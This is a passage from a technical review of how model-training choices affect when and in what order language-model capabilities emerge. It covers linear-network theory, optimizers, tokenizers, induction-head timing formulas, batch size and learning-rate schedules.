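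That explains why two copies of one recipe could share an order at different speeds. It doesn't explain what puts one event before another. For that, the clearest case is the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, split the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns, or modes. Each mode has a strength s, a singular value of the matrix that correlates inputs with outputs. Let u be the strength with which the network currently represents a mode, and λ the learning rate. In a network with one hidden layer, u grows at the rate 2λu(s − u), which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Getting from a starting strength u₀ to a later strength u₁ takes

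t = (1 / 2λs) · ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ]

The learning rate appears only in the leading factor, so halving it doubles the time each mode takes to emerge. The order depends on the data through s, and stronger modes emerge first if all modes start equally small.

With strengths of 4 and 2 and a starting value of 0.001 for both, the network has half learned the stronger mode at 1.04/λ and the weaker one at 1.90/λ. The order would reverse if the weaker mode's starting value were more than about 31 times the stronger mode's. A random seed that caused this reversal would produce a shift δ, while a new learning rate would only change g.

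The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. It remained a reasonable approximation in simulations that started from small random weights, even for a network with a nonlinear step between its layers. Saxe and colleagues think the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem.

#### Stages that add one unit at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account beyond linear networks. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Training slows near a saddle, producing a plateau in the loss, and then speeds up as the network starts using another unit (a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, depending on the architecture). Solutions with few units come first because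 the network passes them on the way to solutions with more.

Stages separate for different reasons in different models. In linear networks, the separation comes from the data, and if all modes have the same strength, the network learns them together. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax step, the separation comes from the random initial weights. Growth there resembles dv/dt = v², in which the largest value grows faster than the rest and its lead keeps widening. A head that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at time 49, when a head that started at 0.01 is still just under 0.02.

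Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus because it narrows the gaps between starting values, whereas widening a linear network has little effect. A different seed or more heads can therefore change when an attention model reaches each stage, but the model still goes from one active head to two to three. This helps explain differences in timing, but the theory orders stages by complexity and doesn't predict at which stage a model learns plurals or currencies.

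#### The optimizer can change the order

The rule that turns gradients into updates, called the optimizer, is not just another clock. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study an optimizer that rebalances each update so that it pushes equally hard in every direction it uses. For linear networks, they compare gradient flow with a simplified version of Muon:

- Under gradient flow, the network learns stronger modes first, and the time for each is proportional to 1/s.
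- Under simplified Muon, all modes grow at the same speed. The weaker ones have less far to go and finish first, in a time proportional to √s.

Under gradient flow, a mode of strength 4 finishes in a quarter of the time that a mode of strength 1 takes. Under simplified Muon, the stronger mode takes twice as long as the weaker one. Because the order reverses, no increasing g maps the finishing times of one run to those of the other, even though the runs share data and architecture. If emergence instead meant reaching a fixed strength that both modes can attain, the two modes would emerge at the same time under simplified Muon.

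They also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, each with a single bright pixel whose position revealed the correct digit. The classifier relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer with ordinary stochastic gradient descent than with Muon. This is some evidence that the effect holds outside linear networks, though image classification is very different from pre-training.

#### Frequency and prerequisites

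A different theory starts from how often a skill is useful. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. Sorted by use, the kth quantum helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to one over that fraction, and the first takes T updates, the kth takes

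T · k^(α+1)

T then changes only the unit, and the frequencies determine both the order in which the quanta are learned and the ratios between their learning times. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as long to learn as the first.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, and small networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. The ratios between learning times look less certain than the order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the scaling exponent for training steps, which means loss falls faster with further training than the model predicts.

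If frequency does set the order, different families should share an order only to the extent that their corpora use skills in similar proportions. More code in the corpus would bring coding skills forward relative to the rest, which is a set of shifts and not a change of clock. (How much real corpora do this is a matter for experiment.)

Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent but suggest that a dependency graph might be more realistic. If a model can't do skill B without skill A, no run can learn B first, whatever its data. A delay to A may also delay B, and the shared part of the delay cancels in the reversal condition, so the order could be stable even when the two events are close together. But most pairs of skills have no such link, so prerequisites give at best a partial order.

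It is also hard to know which tasks are prerequisites. Liu and colleagues build composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as forming a gerund and then putting it in capitals. In 22 of the 76 cases they checked, the composite emerged before at least one of its components. Either the scores were noisy or the model didn't need to pass the simple test to do the combined one. Liu and colleagues note that they designed the dependencies, which may not exist inside the model.

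### Where the theories stop resembling pre-training

A language model is deep and nonlinear, and its training uses noisy batches, a varying learning rate and usually something other than plain gradient descent. Saxe and colleagues do not expect their solutions to remain accurate once a network leaves its nearly linear early phase. Zhang and colleagues analyse the dynamics only for two-layer networks, and in their framework large random initial weights generally eliminate the stages. They find similar stages in simulations of several deeper networks but leave a general theory for future work.

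These theories also assume that the training distribution stays the same throughout a run, but developers sometimes change the data mixture partway through. If examples of a skill are rare before the change, the model may not learn that skill until afterward, so its place in the order would depend partly on when the developers changed the mixture.

The quantities that are supposed to set the order are also hard to measure. Predicting that plurals come before currencies would require knowing each skill's strength or frequency in the corpus. Michaud and colleagues tried to find quanta in real text by grouping predictions that push a model's weights in similar directions. The method took so much computation that they used only the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory implied 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or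 more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

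## Differences between tokenizers

The timing of emergence can differ between families with different tokenizers for two unrelated reasons. A billion tokens may contain more text in one family than in the other, which shifts the measured timing of all tasks but doesn't change their order. The tokenizer may also make a particular task easier or harder to learn, which can change when that task emerges relative to the others.

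### How much text a token covers

Bytes per token is the size of a text in bytes divided by the number of tokens that a tokenizer cuts it into. (An English letter takes one byte in the usual encoding and a Chinese character usually takes three.) Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models of about 1 billion parameters with the same architecture, documents and starting weights but different tokenizers. Each model got about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The researchers then counted the bytes of text that each model had seen. Five of the fourteen show the pattern:

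| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Text in 100B tokens of the mixture | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Farsi word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 GB | 4.40 | 7.72 |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 287 GB | 1.24 | 4.77 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 GB | 1.30 | 4.91 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 1.26 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 GB | 1.24 | 1.93 |

On this mixture, a Llama-3.2 token covers 1.7 times as much text as a GPT-2 token. The two tokenizers differ by only about 3% on English, so nearly all of the gap comes from the other languages. Excluding the two with the smallest vocabularies, the tokenizers in the suite use between 1.14 and 1.44 tokens per English word, a factor of 1.26 from best to worst.

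The suite doesn't include the tokenizers of Pythia, OLMo 2 or Amber, and it has no measurements on code. The gaps are probably wider on code, because GPT-2's tokenizer uses a separate token for each space of indentation, while many newer tokenizers can merge a run of spaces into one token.

An emergence date given in tokens corresponds to different amounts of text under different tokenizers. ByT5's tokens are single bytes, so its 4.40 tokens per English word mean that a word averages 4.40 bytes, leaving out spaces. Dividing this by the other tokenizers' tokens per word gives 3.38 bytes per token for GPT-2 and 3.49 for Llama-3.2. If copying emerges at 6 billion tokens of English, it emerges at 20.3 billion bytes with GPT-2's tokenizer and 21.0 billion with Llama-3.2's. On the five-language mixture, the same 6 billion tokens would be 15.8 billion bytes with GPT-2's tokenizer and 27.1 billion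 with Llama-3.2's.

Reported dates of emergence often differ by much more than the tokenizer correction. Aoyama and colleagues cite one earlier study that found induction heads emerging at 64 million to 2 billion tokens, a 31-fold range, and another that found 1 to 3 billion. For two families trained on English, a correction of 1.26 would change a threefold difference in dates to 2.4-fold or 3.8-fold, depending on its direction. Most of a severalfold gap must therefore come from something other than the tokenizers, unless the corpora contain a lot of code or text in other languages.

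It is debatable whether bytes are a better unit than tokens for measuring training. Altıntaş and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens because equal amounts of text would have meant different numbers of updates, leaving some models relatively undertrained. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also fixes the token budget in its 25 controlled comparisons, and warns that the models in a pair may have seen different amounts of text. A comparison can match the number of updates by fixing tokens or the amount of text by fixing bytes, but generally not both, so a careful one would report emergence dates in both units.

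### Loss per token and bits per byte

Measuring training progress by loss doesn't avoid the problem, because loss per token depends on token size. If model A has a loss of 3.0 per token and averages 4.5 bytes per token, and model B has a loss of 2.4 and averages 3 bytes, B looks better. But B's tokens are shorter, and the second half of a word is easy to guess after the first half. Even untrained models differ, since spreading probability evenly gives a loss of 10.4 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 12.5 with one of 256,000. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, has the same flaw.

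The usual repair is to divide by the amount of text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the loss to bits. A scores 0.96 and B scores 1.15, so A predicts the text better, provided both models read the same text. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes bits per byte as a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity.

That fixes the unit, but some tokenizers discard part of the text. XGLM's, for instance, reduces tabs and repeated spaces to a single space. The model then never has to predict the removed bytes, even if they still count in the denominator. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* compares a tokenizer that drops some bytes with a repaired version of the same design. The repaired version had higher (worse) average bits per byte across 31 languages, presumably because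 its model had more to predict.

Matching two runs by bits per byte doesn't ensure that they have reached the same stage on any particular task. Meister trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizer configurations and looked for tokenizer properties that predicted the results. The best predictor of bits per byte was how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, with a rank correlation of -0.80, but this property did not significantly predict accuracy on a coding benchmark or on two grammar benchmarks.

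It also doesn't make individual words comparable. Meister cites a finding by Lesci and co-authors that a string can be up to 17 times as probable when it has its own token as when it is split into two, a difference of about 4 bits of surprisal. If a study counts a word as learned when its surprisal falls below a fixed value, the word may seem to emerge earlier in the family whose tokenizer keeps it whole.

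(The label itself needs checking. Altıntaş and colleagues publish curves labelled bits per byte but describe them as loss divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That formula contains no byte count and gives a different quantity.)

### Tasks that depend on the tokenizer

A model receives "strawberry" as one or more token numbers, which don't show the letters. To reverse the word, it has to know how each token is spelled, and ordinary text rarely states that. It doesn't need to know spellings to reverse the order of the words in a sentence. Liu and colleagues' 91-task suite includes string tasks, so differences between tokenizers could affect its results.

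In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 10 million parameters that differed only in vocabulary and tokenizer. Vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 entries, and the multi-character tokens were 4, 6 or 8 characters long. Each model learned 7 word tasks, such as reversing the order of words, and 12 character tasks, such as removing a given letter. The character tasks emerged later as the vocabulary grew and as the tokens got longer. The word tasks were also delayed, but less.

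For the character tasks, the number of updates before emergence was roughly proportional to

√(vocabulary size × characters per token)

At a fixed token length, increasing the vocabulary from 256 to 32,768 entries would delay the character tasks by a factor of about 11. A constant conversion from tokens to bytes could not remove that delay, because the word tasks are delayed less.

To test the cause, Cosma and colleagues added a small module that gives the model access to the letters of each token. The character tasks then emerged early at every vocabulary size, while the word tasks changed little. This is good evidence that the hidden letters delay the character tasks.

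The factor of 11 probably doesn't carry over to public model families. The sentences consisted of words drawn at random with equal probability, so in a larger vocabulary each word appeared less often, and the model had to learn the spelling of every one. With real text, a larger vocabulary mostly adds rarer strings, and the model still sees the common words often. But real text is harder in other ways. When the researchers trained on Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 tokenizers, the standard model didn't learn the character composition of words in 750,000 updates. The character tasks in those runs are therefore censored events and can't be ordered relative to each other.

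A comparison between public models even points in the opposite direction. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) trained simple classifiers to recover letters from token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. The classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They did much worse for Amber, which had the smallest vocabulary in the comparison. But these models also differ from Amber in data and length of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

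Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, found that finished models do worse on questions about a letter's position in a word when the token containing that letter is longer. This doesn't show when the models learned to answer such questions. *StochasTok* reports that varying how a vocabulary splits the same text during pre-training lets models learn spelling that they otherwise miss.

#### Arithmetic and induction

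Tokenizers also split numbers differently. Phi-3's tokenizer makes every digit a token, while Llama-3.2's splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. GPT-2's tokenizer separates numbers from letters, but its learned vocabulary determines how the digits are grouped. Llama-3.2's method splits 1337 into 133 and 7 but keeps 250 whole, so to add 1337 and 250, a model has to match the 7 with the 0 inside the token 250. With single-digit tokens, each column of the sum has its own tokens.

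Meister cites Singh and Strouse for the finding that digit tokenization alone made a difference of about 20% in mathematics accuracy. This figure doesn't show how much earlier or later arithmetic would emerge in training. But if a study counts arithmetic as emerged only when a model scores 0.8, a loss of accuracy that large could keep the model from ever reaching the threshold.

Induction tests built from random tokens still depend on the tokenizer, even though they don't involve spelling or meaning. A random draw from a larger vocabulary tends to include more tokens that are rare in the training text, which may make the test harder early in training. Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect when induction heads emerge. They also point out that splitting words into fragments adds repeated pairs of tokens to the training text, since a name made of two tokens produces the same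 pair every time it recurs.

The extra pairs may affect timing less than expected. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages with repeated pairs, more repetition made induction heads strengthen faster but had no significant effect on when they started to form.

### Does the order change?

None of these controlled experiments compares the order in which ordinary capabilities emerge across tokenizers. Cosma and colleagues report emergence points but do not rank their 19 tasks. Altıntaş and colleagues publish loss curves but give task scores only for finished models. It remains unknown whether changing only the tokenizer would change the order in which models learn a broad set of tasks.

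The closest evidence comes from artificial data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trains models on sequences that follow the patterns ABA or ABB, and tracks accuracy and an internal mechanism that handles the pattern symbolically. Accuracy and the mechanism emerge at about the same time when the vocabulary has 500 or more distinct symbols, but accuracy converges first with the smallest vocabularies.

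Model size also affects this. With 50 symbols, a 12-layer model showed no sign of the mechanism on the researchers' measure when its accuracy converged, while a 2-layer model scored 96%. Vocabulary size can affect the relative timing of a capability and a mechanism. But vocabulary size here means the number of symbols in the data, and changing that is different from tokenizing the same text in different ways.

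The final scores of the TokSuite models suggest that tokenizers could also change the order in which tasks emerge. The model with mBERT's tokenizer did better on simple questions in Turkish (88%) than on science and technology questions (67%), while the model with Qwen-3's tokenizer did worse on the simple questions (70% versus 95%). Their training differed only in the tokenizer and, as a result, in the amount of text seen. The example is weak evidence at best, because these scores are among the most extreme of fourteen models and each set has at most 44 questions.

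Researchers can also choose test items that the tokenizers treat alike. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested only words that are single tokens in every model they studied, and counted n-grams over words instead of tokens. Pythia models and GPT-2 models trained on a different corpus with a different tokenizer both followed the progression that Chang and co-authors had found, with predictions moving from single-word frequencies to longer and longer word sequences. But the test excluded every word that any of the tokenizers splits, and the choice of tokenizer is most likely to matter for those words.

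## Batch size, context length and learning-rate schedule

The same number of tokens can train two model families by different amounts, even if they use the same tokenizer. Batch size and context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence) determine how many tokens go into one update, and the learning rate determines how far that update moves the weights. Runs with different batch sizes develop induction heads after different numbers of tokens and different numbers of updates, so neither count alone determines when induction heads emerge.

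### A formula for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, each on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with the context length fixed at 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16 sequences. Most of the models had 50 million parameters, but some had 125 million or 350 million.

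On their repeated-sequence test, an attention head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They tracked the best head's score over 30 checkpoints and took the first knot as the emergence point.

Larger batches and longer contexts both led to emergence after fewer updates but more tokens. With contexts of 16 tokens or less, no induction heads formed. The researchers then fitted a formula to 35 models, 29 of their own and six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For a batch of B sequences with C tokens each, the number of updates at emergence is

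U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each update gives the number of tokens at emergence:

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no detectable difference.

Here is what the formula gives for two batch sizes at a context of 1,024 tokens:

| Induction heads emerge at | Batch of 16 | Batch of 512 |
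|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2,800 | 780 |
| Tokens | 46 million | 410 million |
| Share of a 1-billion-token run | 4.6% | 41% |

Induction heads emerge 3.6 times earlier in the large-batch run when measured in updates, but 8.9 times later when measured in tokens. A claim that they emerge earlier with large batches is ambiguous unless it specifies which unit is used.

The exponent of B in the first formula would be 0 if only updates mattered and 1 if only tokens mattered. It is 0.37 because a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the best direction for the weights, so each update achieves more, but less than twice as much when the batch size doubles. Aoyama and colleagues propose a compromise measure of training progress, token-weighted updates, which multiplies the number of updates by B^0.37 C^0.62. The formula predicts that induction heads emerge at 574,000 token-weighted updates in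 every run. However, they chose the exponents to produce this result, so the measure may not suit anything else.

B and C also have different exponents, so tokens per update alone don't determine when emergence occurs. Halving the batch size and doubling the context length leaves tokens per update unchanged, but the formula then puts emergence about 16% earlier in both updates and tokens.

### How well the formula holds

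The researchers trained six of the combinations with two additional random seeds. The reported emergence points appear to be base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. If so, the standard deviations between seeds correspond to about 2% to 16% of the number of updates, which is small compared with the differences between batch sizes.

The formula's own errors are larger. At a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048, the three seeds average about 2,900 updates, but the formula predicts 1,800. When the researchers fitted it to 80% of the models and predicted the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance in the logarithm of updates. This range may overstate the formula's accuracy, because all six Pythia models share one batch size and one context length, so a test model could be nearly identical to some of the models used for fitting.

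The effect of batch size also weakens at larger batches, which a single exponent does not capture. At a context length of 1,024, emergence occurs after about 3,200 updates with a batch size of 16, 970 with 128 and 810 with 512, averaged over seeds. Going from 16 to 128 therefore reduces the number of updates by a factor of 3.3, but going from 128 to 512 reduces it by a factor of only 1.2. The formula predicts factors of 2.2 and 1.7.

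Aoyama and colleagues connect this flattening to the critical batch size, beyond which additional sequences do little to improve an update. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in OLMo models and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. A large batch should therefore waste more tokens early in a run than later, and increasing the batch size should delay early events by a larger factor than late ones, measured in tokens. That would change the ratios between the times of events but not, by itself, their order.

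The same study trained OLMo 1B with a batch size that started small and grew with the critical batch size, and reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates. Because the number of tokens per update changes during such a run, an event that occurs at twice the token count of another no longer occurs at twice the update count, though it still comes later.

The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the batch-size effect. All of Aoyama and colleagues' own runs used a peak rate of 0.0005 and a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the rate. Training on a billion tokens takes about 61,000 updates with a batch size of 16 but only 1,900 with a batch size of 512. In the small-batch run, induction heads form while the rate is still close to its peak. In the large-batch run, they form 41% of the way through, when a cosine schedule that ends at zero would have cut the rate to about 65%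 of its peak. Raising the learning rate along with the batch size might give a different exponent.

### Longer contexts make retrieval harder

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context affects the emergence of induction heads in three ways. It puts more tokens into each update and provides more repeated pairs of tokens to learn from, both of which should make the heads emerge earlier. But the model also has to find the right earlier token among more candidates, which should delay emergence. In extra runs with a batch of 128 and contexts up to 4,096 tokens, emergence seemed to come later again at the longest contexts. They aren't sure that harder retrieval is the cause, but if it is, the formula may apply only to shorter contexts.

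Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study a task that mostly isolates the third effect. The model sees a list of N items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again, and has to give its label. Their simplified two-layer model needs to learn three things:

- In the first layer, each label has to attend to the item before it.
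- In the second layer, the repeated item has to attend to the label that belongs to it.
- The output has to pass that label on.

The model provably learns its parts in reverse order, first the output, then the second layer, then the first. When the list is long enough, doubling its length roughly doubles the time until the output emerges and quadruples the time for each of the other two. The order is the same at every length, although the ratios between the emergence times change. The proof assumes that weights start at zero, updates are infinitely small and gradients are averaged over all possible data. This averaging leaves no sampling noise for a longer list to reduce.

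This order arises because attending to the right label cannot lower the loss until the output uses what the attention retrieves. The output can start learning first because untrained attention layers return an average of everything in the list, which includes the correct label.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained more standard two-layer models on a similar task and measured the time to reach 5% accuracy. This time grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it 4.8 times as long. It also grew with vocabulary size to the power 0.79. In a related regression task, they found that the exponents depended on the optimizer, the architecture and details of the task, so Aoyama and colleagues' exponents may not apply to a family with a different recipe.

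Measured in updates, these results show the opposite of Aoyama and colleagues' main experiment, where induction heads emerged earlier with longer contexts. Measured in tokens, longer contexts delay emergence in all of these experiments, but partly for different reasons. In ordinary text, a longer context uses more tokens per update, which is enough to raise the token count at emergence even when the number of updates falls.

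### Repetition changes the slope

In Aoyama and colleagues' experiment on repeated pairs, the amount of repetition had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the slope of the prefix-matching score and -0.64 with its starting point. Only the correlation with slope was statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, though, there were only about seven runs, too few to rule out that repetition makes the start slightly earlier.

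Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition within the context made emergence happen up to four times sooner. The results are compatible because the two studies date different events. If two curves start rising at the same time, the steeper one reaches 5% accuracy first. Families whose corpora differ in repetition could therefore have the same first knot but cross a threshold at different times.

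The corpora differ in how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. Aoyama and colleagues measured this in sequences of 1,024 GPT-2 tokens and found an average of 14% in CC100, the web corpus they trained on, and 54% in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia.

They also trained 60 models on generated text in which they controlled frequency, the share of tokens that had already occurred in the sequence, and reliability, the share of those repeats followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and the final score was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. Heads never formed at a reliability of 10%, but this cutoff doesn't carry over directly to natural text. Models trained on 64-token sequences of CC100 formed induction heads even though the average reliability in those sequences is about 7%.

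A last experiment used artificial languages. When repetition was near the cutoff, induction heads formed only in a language that had dependencies between neighbouring words, categories of similar words, and a few very common words among many rare ones. With abundant repetition, the dependencies were enough. (Without them, the prefix-matching score stayed low, but other metrics still showed some induction-like behaviour.)

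### Exponents that differ can reverse an order

The formula describes a single mechanism. Another mechanism with a different exponent for batch size could change places with it.

Suppose a second mechanism, invented for this example, emerges after 27,900 / B^0.70 updates at batch size B and a context length of 1,024. With a batch of 16, it emerges at 4,000 updates, after the induction heads at 2,800. With a batch of 512, it emerges at 350 updates, before the induction heads at 780. The two would emerge at the same update with a batch of about 47. The order would still reverse if training progress were measured in tokens or any other unit instead of updates.

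Aoyama and colleagues' fits give different batch-size exponents for different metrics. When they fitted the same kind of formula to the point in training at which accuracy on the repeated sequence starts to rise, the exponent was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.71). That interval doesn't overlap the one for the prefix-matching score, 0.29 to 0.45. In the example run they plot, accuracy starts to rise only slightly later than attention, but at a context of 1,024, the fitted formulas put accuracy 3.2 times as late as attention with a batch of 16 and 1.5 times as late with a batch of 512.

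The time at which accuracy improves is less certain with large batches. At a batch size of 512, accuracy stays so low that the model appears to fail the task, even though the rank of the correct token improves abruptly. The fitted formulas place this improvement in rank after the change in attention at a batch size of 16 (1.2 times as late) but before it at 512 (0.8 times as late). These gaps are within the errors of the fits, so they are only weak evidence that the order reverses. They do show that we shouldn't assume a shared exponent when comparing events that occur close together.

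Attention sinks may provide a better test. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained 60-million-parameter models with a context of 2,048 tokens and batches of 1 million tokens, and sinks appeared between updates 1,000 and 2,000. The induction-head formula gives about 500 updates for that batch size and context, so induction heads should come first. Gu and colleagues also report that batch size doesn't affect the emergence of sinks. If that means sinks would still appear between updates 1,000 and 2,000 with a batch of 16, they would come before induction heads, which took about 2,900 updates at that batch size and context. The two studies used different data and learning rates, so this prediction should be tested in a single set of runs.

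### Warm-up and decay

Most schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. A slow warm-up delays the earliest events the most, relative to their dates. After that, two designs are common. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the cosine schedule as

rate = minimum + ½ (peak − minimum) (1 + cos(π (t − w) / (T − w)))

where t is the current update, w the last update of the warm-up and T the planned total. The other design, warmup-stable-decay, keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end.

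With a cosine schedule, the learning rate at a given token count depends on the planned length of the run. If two runs of 300 billion and 4 trillion tokens, about the lengths of Pythia and OLMo 2, both decay to zero, their rates are both still above 99% of their peaks at 6 billion tokens. At 150 billion, the short run's rate has fallen to half its peak, while the long run's is still above 99%. Cosine decay should therefore have little effect on a comparison of when copying emerges if it emerges early in both runs, but it could have a large effect for a capability that emerges at 150 billion tokens.

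The last checkpoint of a short cosine run isn't equivalent to a checkpoint of a longer run at the same token count either. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), resuming a run after its cosine schedule has ended gives worse results than planning the longer schedule from the start.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points out that decay can begin at any point in a constant phase, which avoids this dependence on run length. Two runs with the same warm-up and constant rate follow the same schedule until one of them starts its decay, whatever their total lengths.

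Gu and colleagues found that a lower learning rate delayed attention sinks and left the finished models with weaker ones, even after additional updates. Under gradient flow, more updates would have fully made up for the lower rate.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that either removing learning-rate decay or extending training produces more sinks. Both changes increase the sum of the learning rates over the run, so this result alone could be explained by the schedule only changing how quickly training progresses. Together, the two studies suggest that the schedule does change how quickly sinks form, but that it also has other effects.

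Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero at each update, also affects how many heads become sinks. When Gu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 18% to 41%, while the loss rose only from 3.73 to 3.80. With a fixed threshold of 30%, sinks would count as having emerged in the run with the higher weight decay but not in the other.

### What happens during annealing

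Annealing is the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls toward zero. The loss often drops quickly during this phase, which can look like a burst of learning. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the drop by splitting the loss into two parts. One part comes from weights that are still too close to their initial values. The other comes from the random noise of training on small batches, which keeps moving the weights away from a good solution. Lowering the learning rate mainly reduces this noise.

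A model may therefore have been capable of a task for some time before its score first passes a threshold during annealing. Many such tasks could pass together, at a time that depends on when the developers began to lower the learning rate. A cosine schedule spreads the same reduction in noise over much of the run, so the tasks would pass at different times. Checkpoints from one family's constant phase are thus a poor match for those from the second half of another family's cosine schedule, even at equal token counts.

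One way to check is to take several checkpoints from the constant phase, anneal each for the same number of tokens on the same data, and test the results. If the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens passes a task's threshold after annealing, but the unannealed model doesn't pass it until much later, the schedule was hiding the capability. Dating every task with the annealed checkpoints would give an order in which all tasks have had the same reduction in noise. This takes more compute than testing saved checkpoints, because each one needs additional training.

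Controlled comparisons of schedules usually report overall results. *IMU-1* (2026) compared the training loss under several schedules:

| Schedule | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| Constant, no decay | 3.188 |
| Constant, decay over the last 10% | 3.234 |
| Constant, decay over the last 20% | 3.125 |
| Constant, decay over the last 30% | 3.172 |

The paper attributes the poor result for 10% to too little decay. But no decay did better, so the differences may largely be noise between runs. The results don't establish how long a decay should be, and they don't cover individual capabilities.

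*WSM* (2025) took a checkpoint trained on 7 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion from a fixed dataset, varying only the curve along which the learning rate fell to zero between runs. A curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens gave the best benchmark results. The comparison doesn't track when individual capabilities emerge, so it can't show whether some of them benefit earlier than others.

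Outside such experiments, developers often change the data mixture during annealing, so an improvement in mathematics, for instance, could come from the new data or the lower learning rate.

### Fraction of the run

For early events, dividing each date by the length of its run usually makes runs of different lengths harder to compare. For Pythia's batch size and context length, the induction-head formula gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. That is 0.27% of a 300-billion-token run and 0.02% of a 4-trillion-token run. If the two runs had the same recipe and warm-up, their early training would be almost identical, yet the fractions would differ by a factor of 13.

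Events caused by annealing are the opposite case. If both runs lower the learning rate over their last 10%, the decay starts at 270 billion tokens in one and 3.6 trillion in the other. A task that improves because of the decay would emerge at about the same fraction of each run but at very different token counts, so no single measure of training progress can align both kinds of event.

There is good evidence that, under strict conditions, loss curves from different models can align when plotted against the fraction of training completed. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) trained models of different sizes, each for the length that makes best use of the available computation. Plotted this way, their curves were nearly identical once an estimate of the unavoidable loss was subtracted and the results were rescaled.

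Bergsma and colleagues found the same pattern in larger language models, using a simpler rescaling that divides each curve by its final loss. The curves lined up only when three things matched:

- the learning-rate schedule
- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the optimizer's timescale, which is roughly the fraction of the run over which it averages its updates

The timescale equals the tokens per update divided by the product of the learning rate, weight decay and total number of tokens. In a 610-million-parameter model, changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had similar effects on the loss curve when it changed the timescale by the same amount. This supports treating the three settings partly as joint controls on the pace of training, at least for the overall loss.

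Public families don't meet these conditions. Pythia's smallest model saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter and its largest about 25. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, Amber saw roughly 180 tokens per parameter and OLMo 2 roughly 570. Bergsma and colleagues found that with more tokens per parameter, the loss falls earlier as a fraction of the run and then stays flat for longer. The timescale also differs. Extending a run from 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens without changing the other settings makes the timescale 13 times shorter. In the Llama-2 family, where tokens per parameter and the timescale both vary, the loss curves don't line up.

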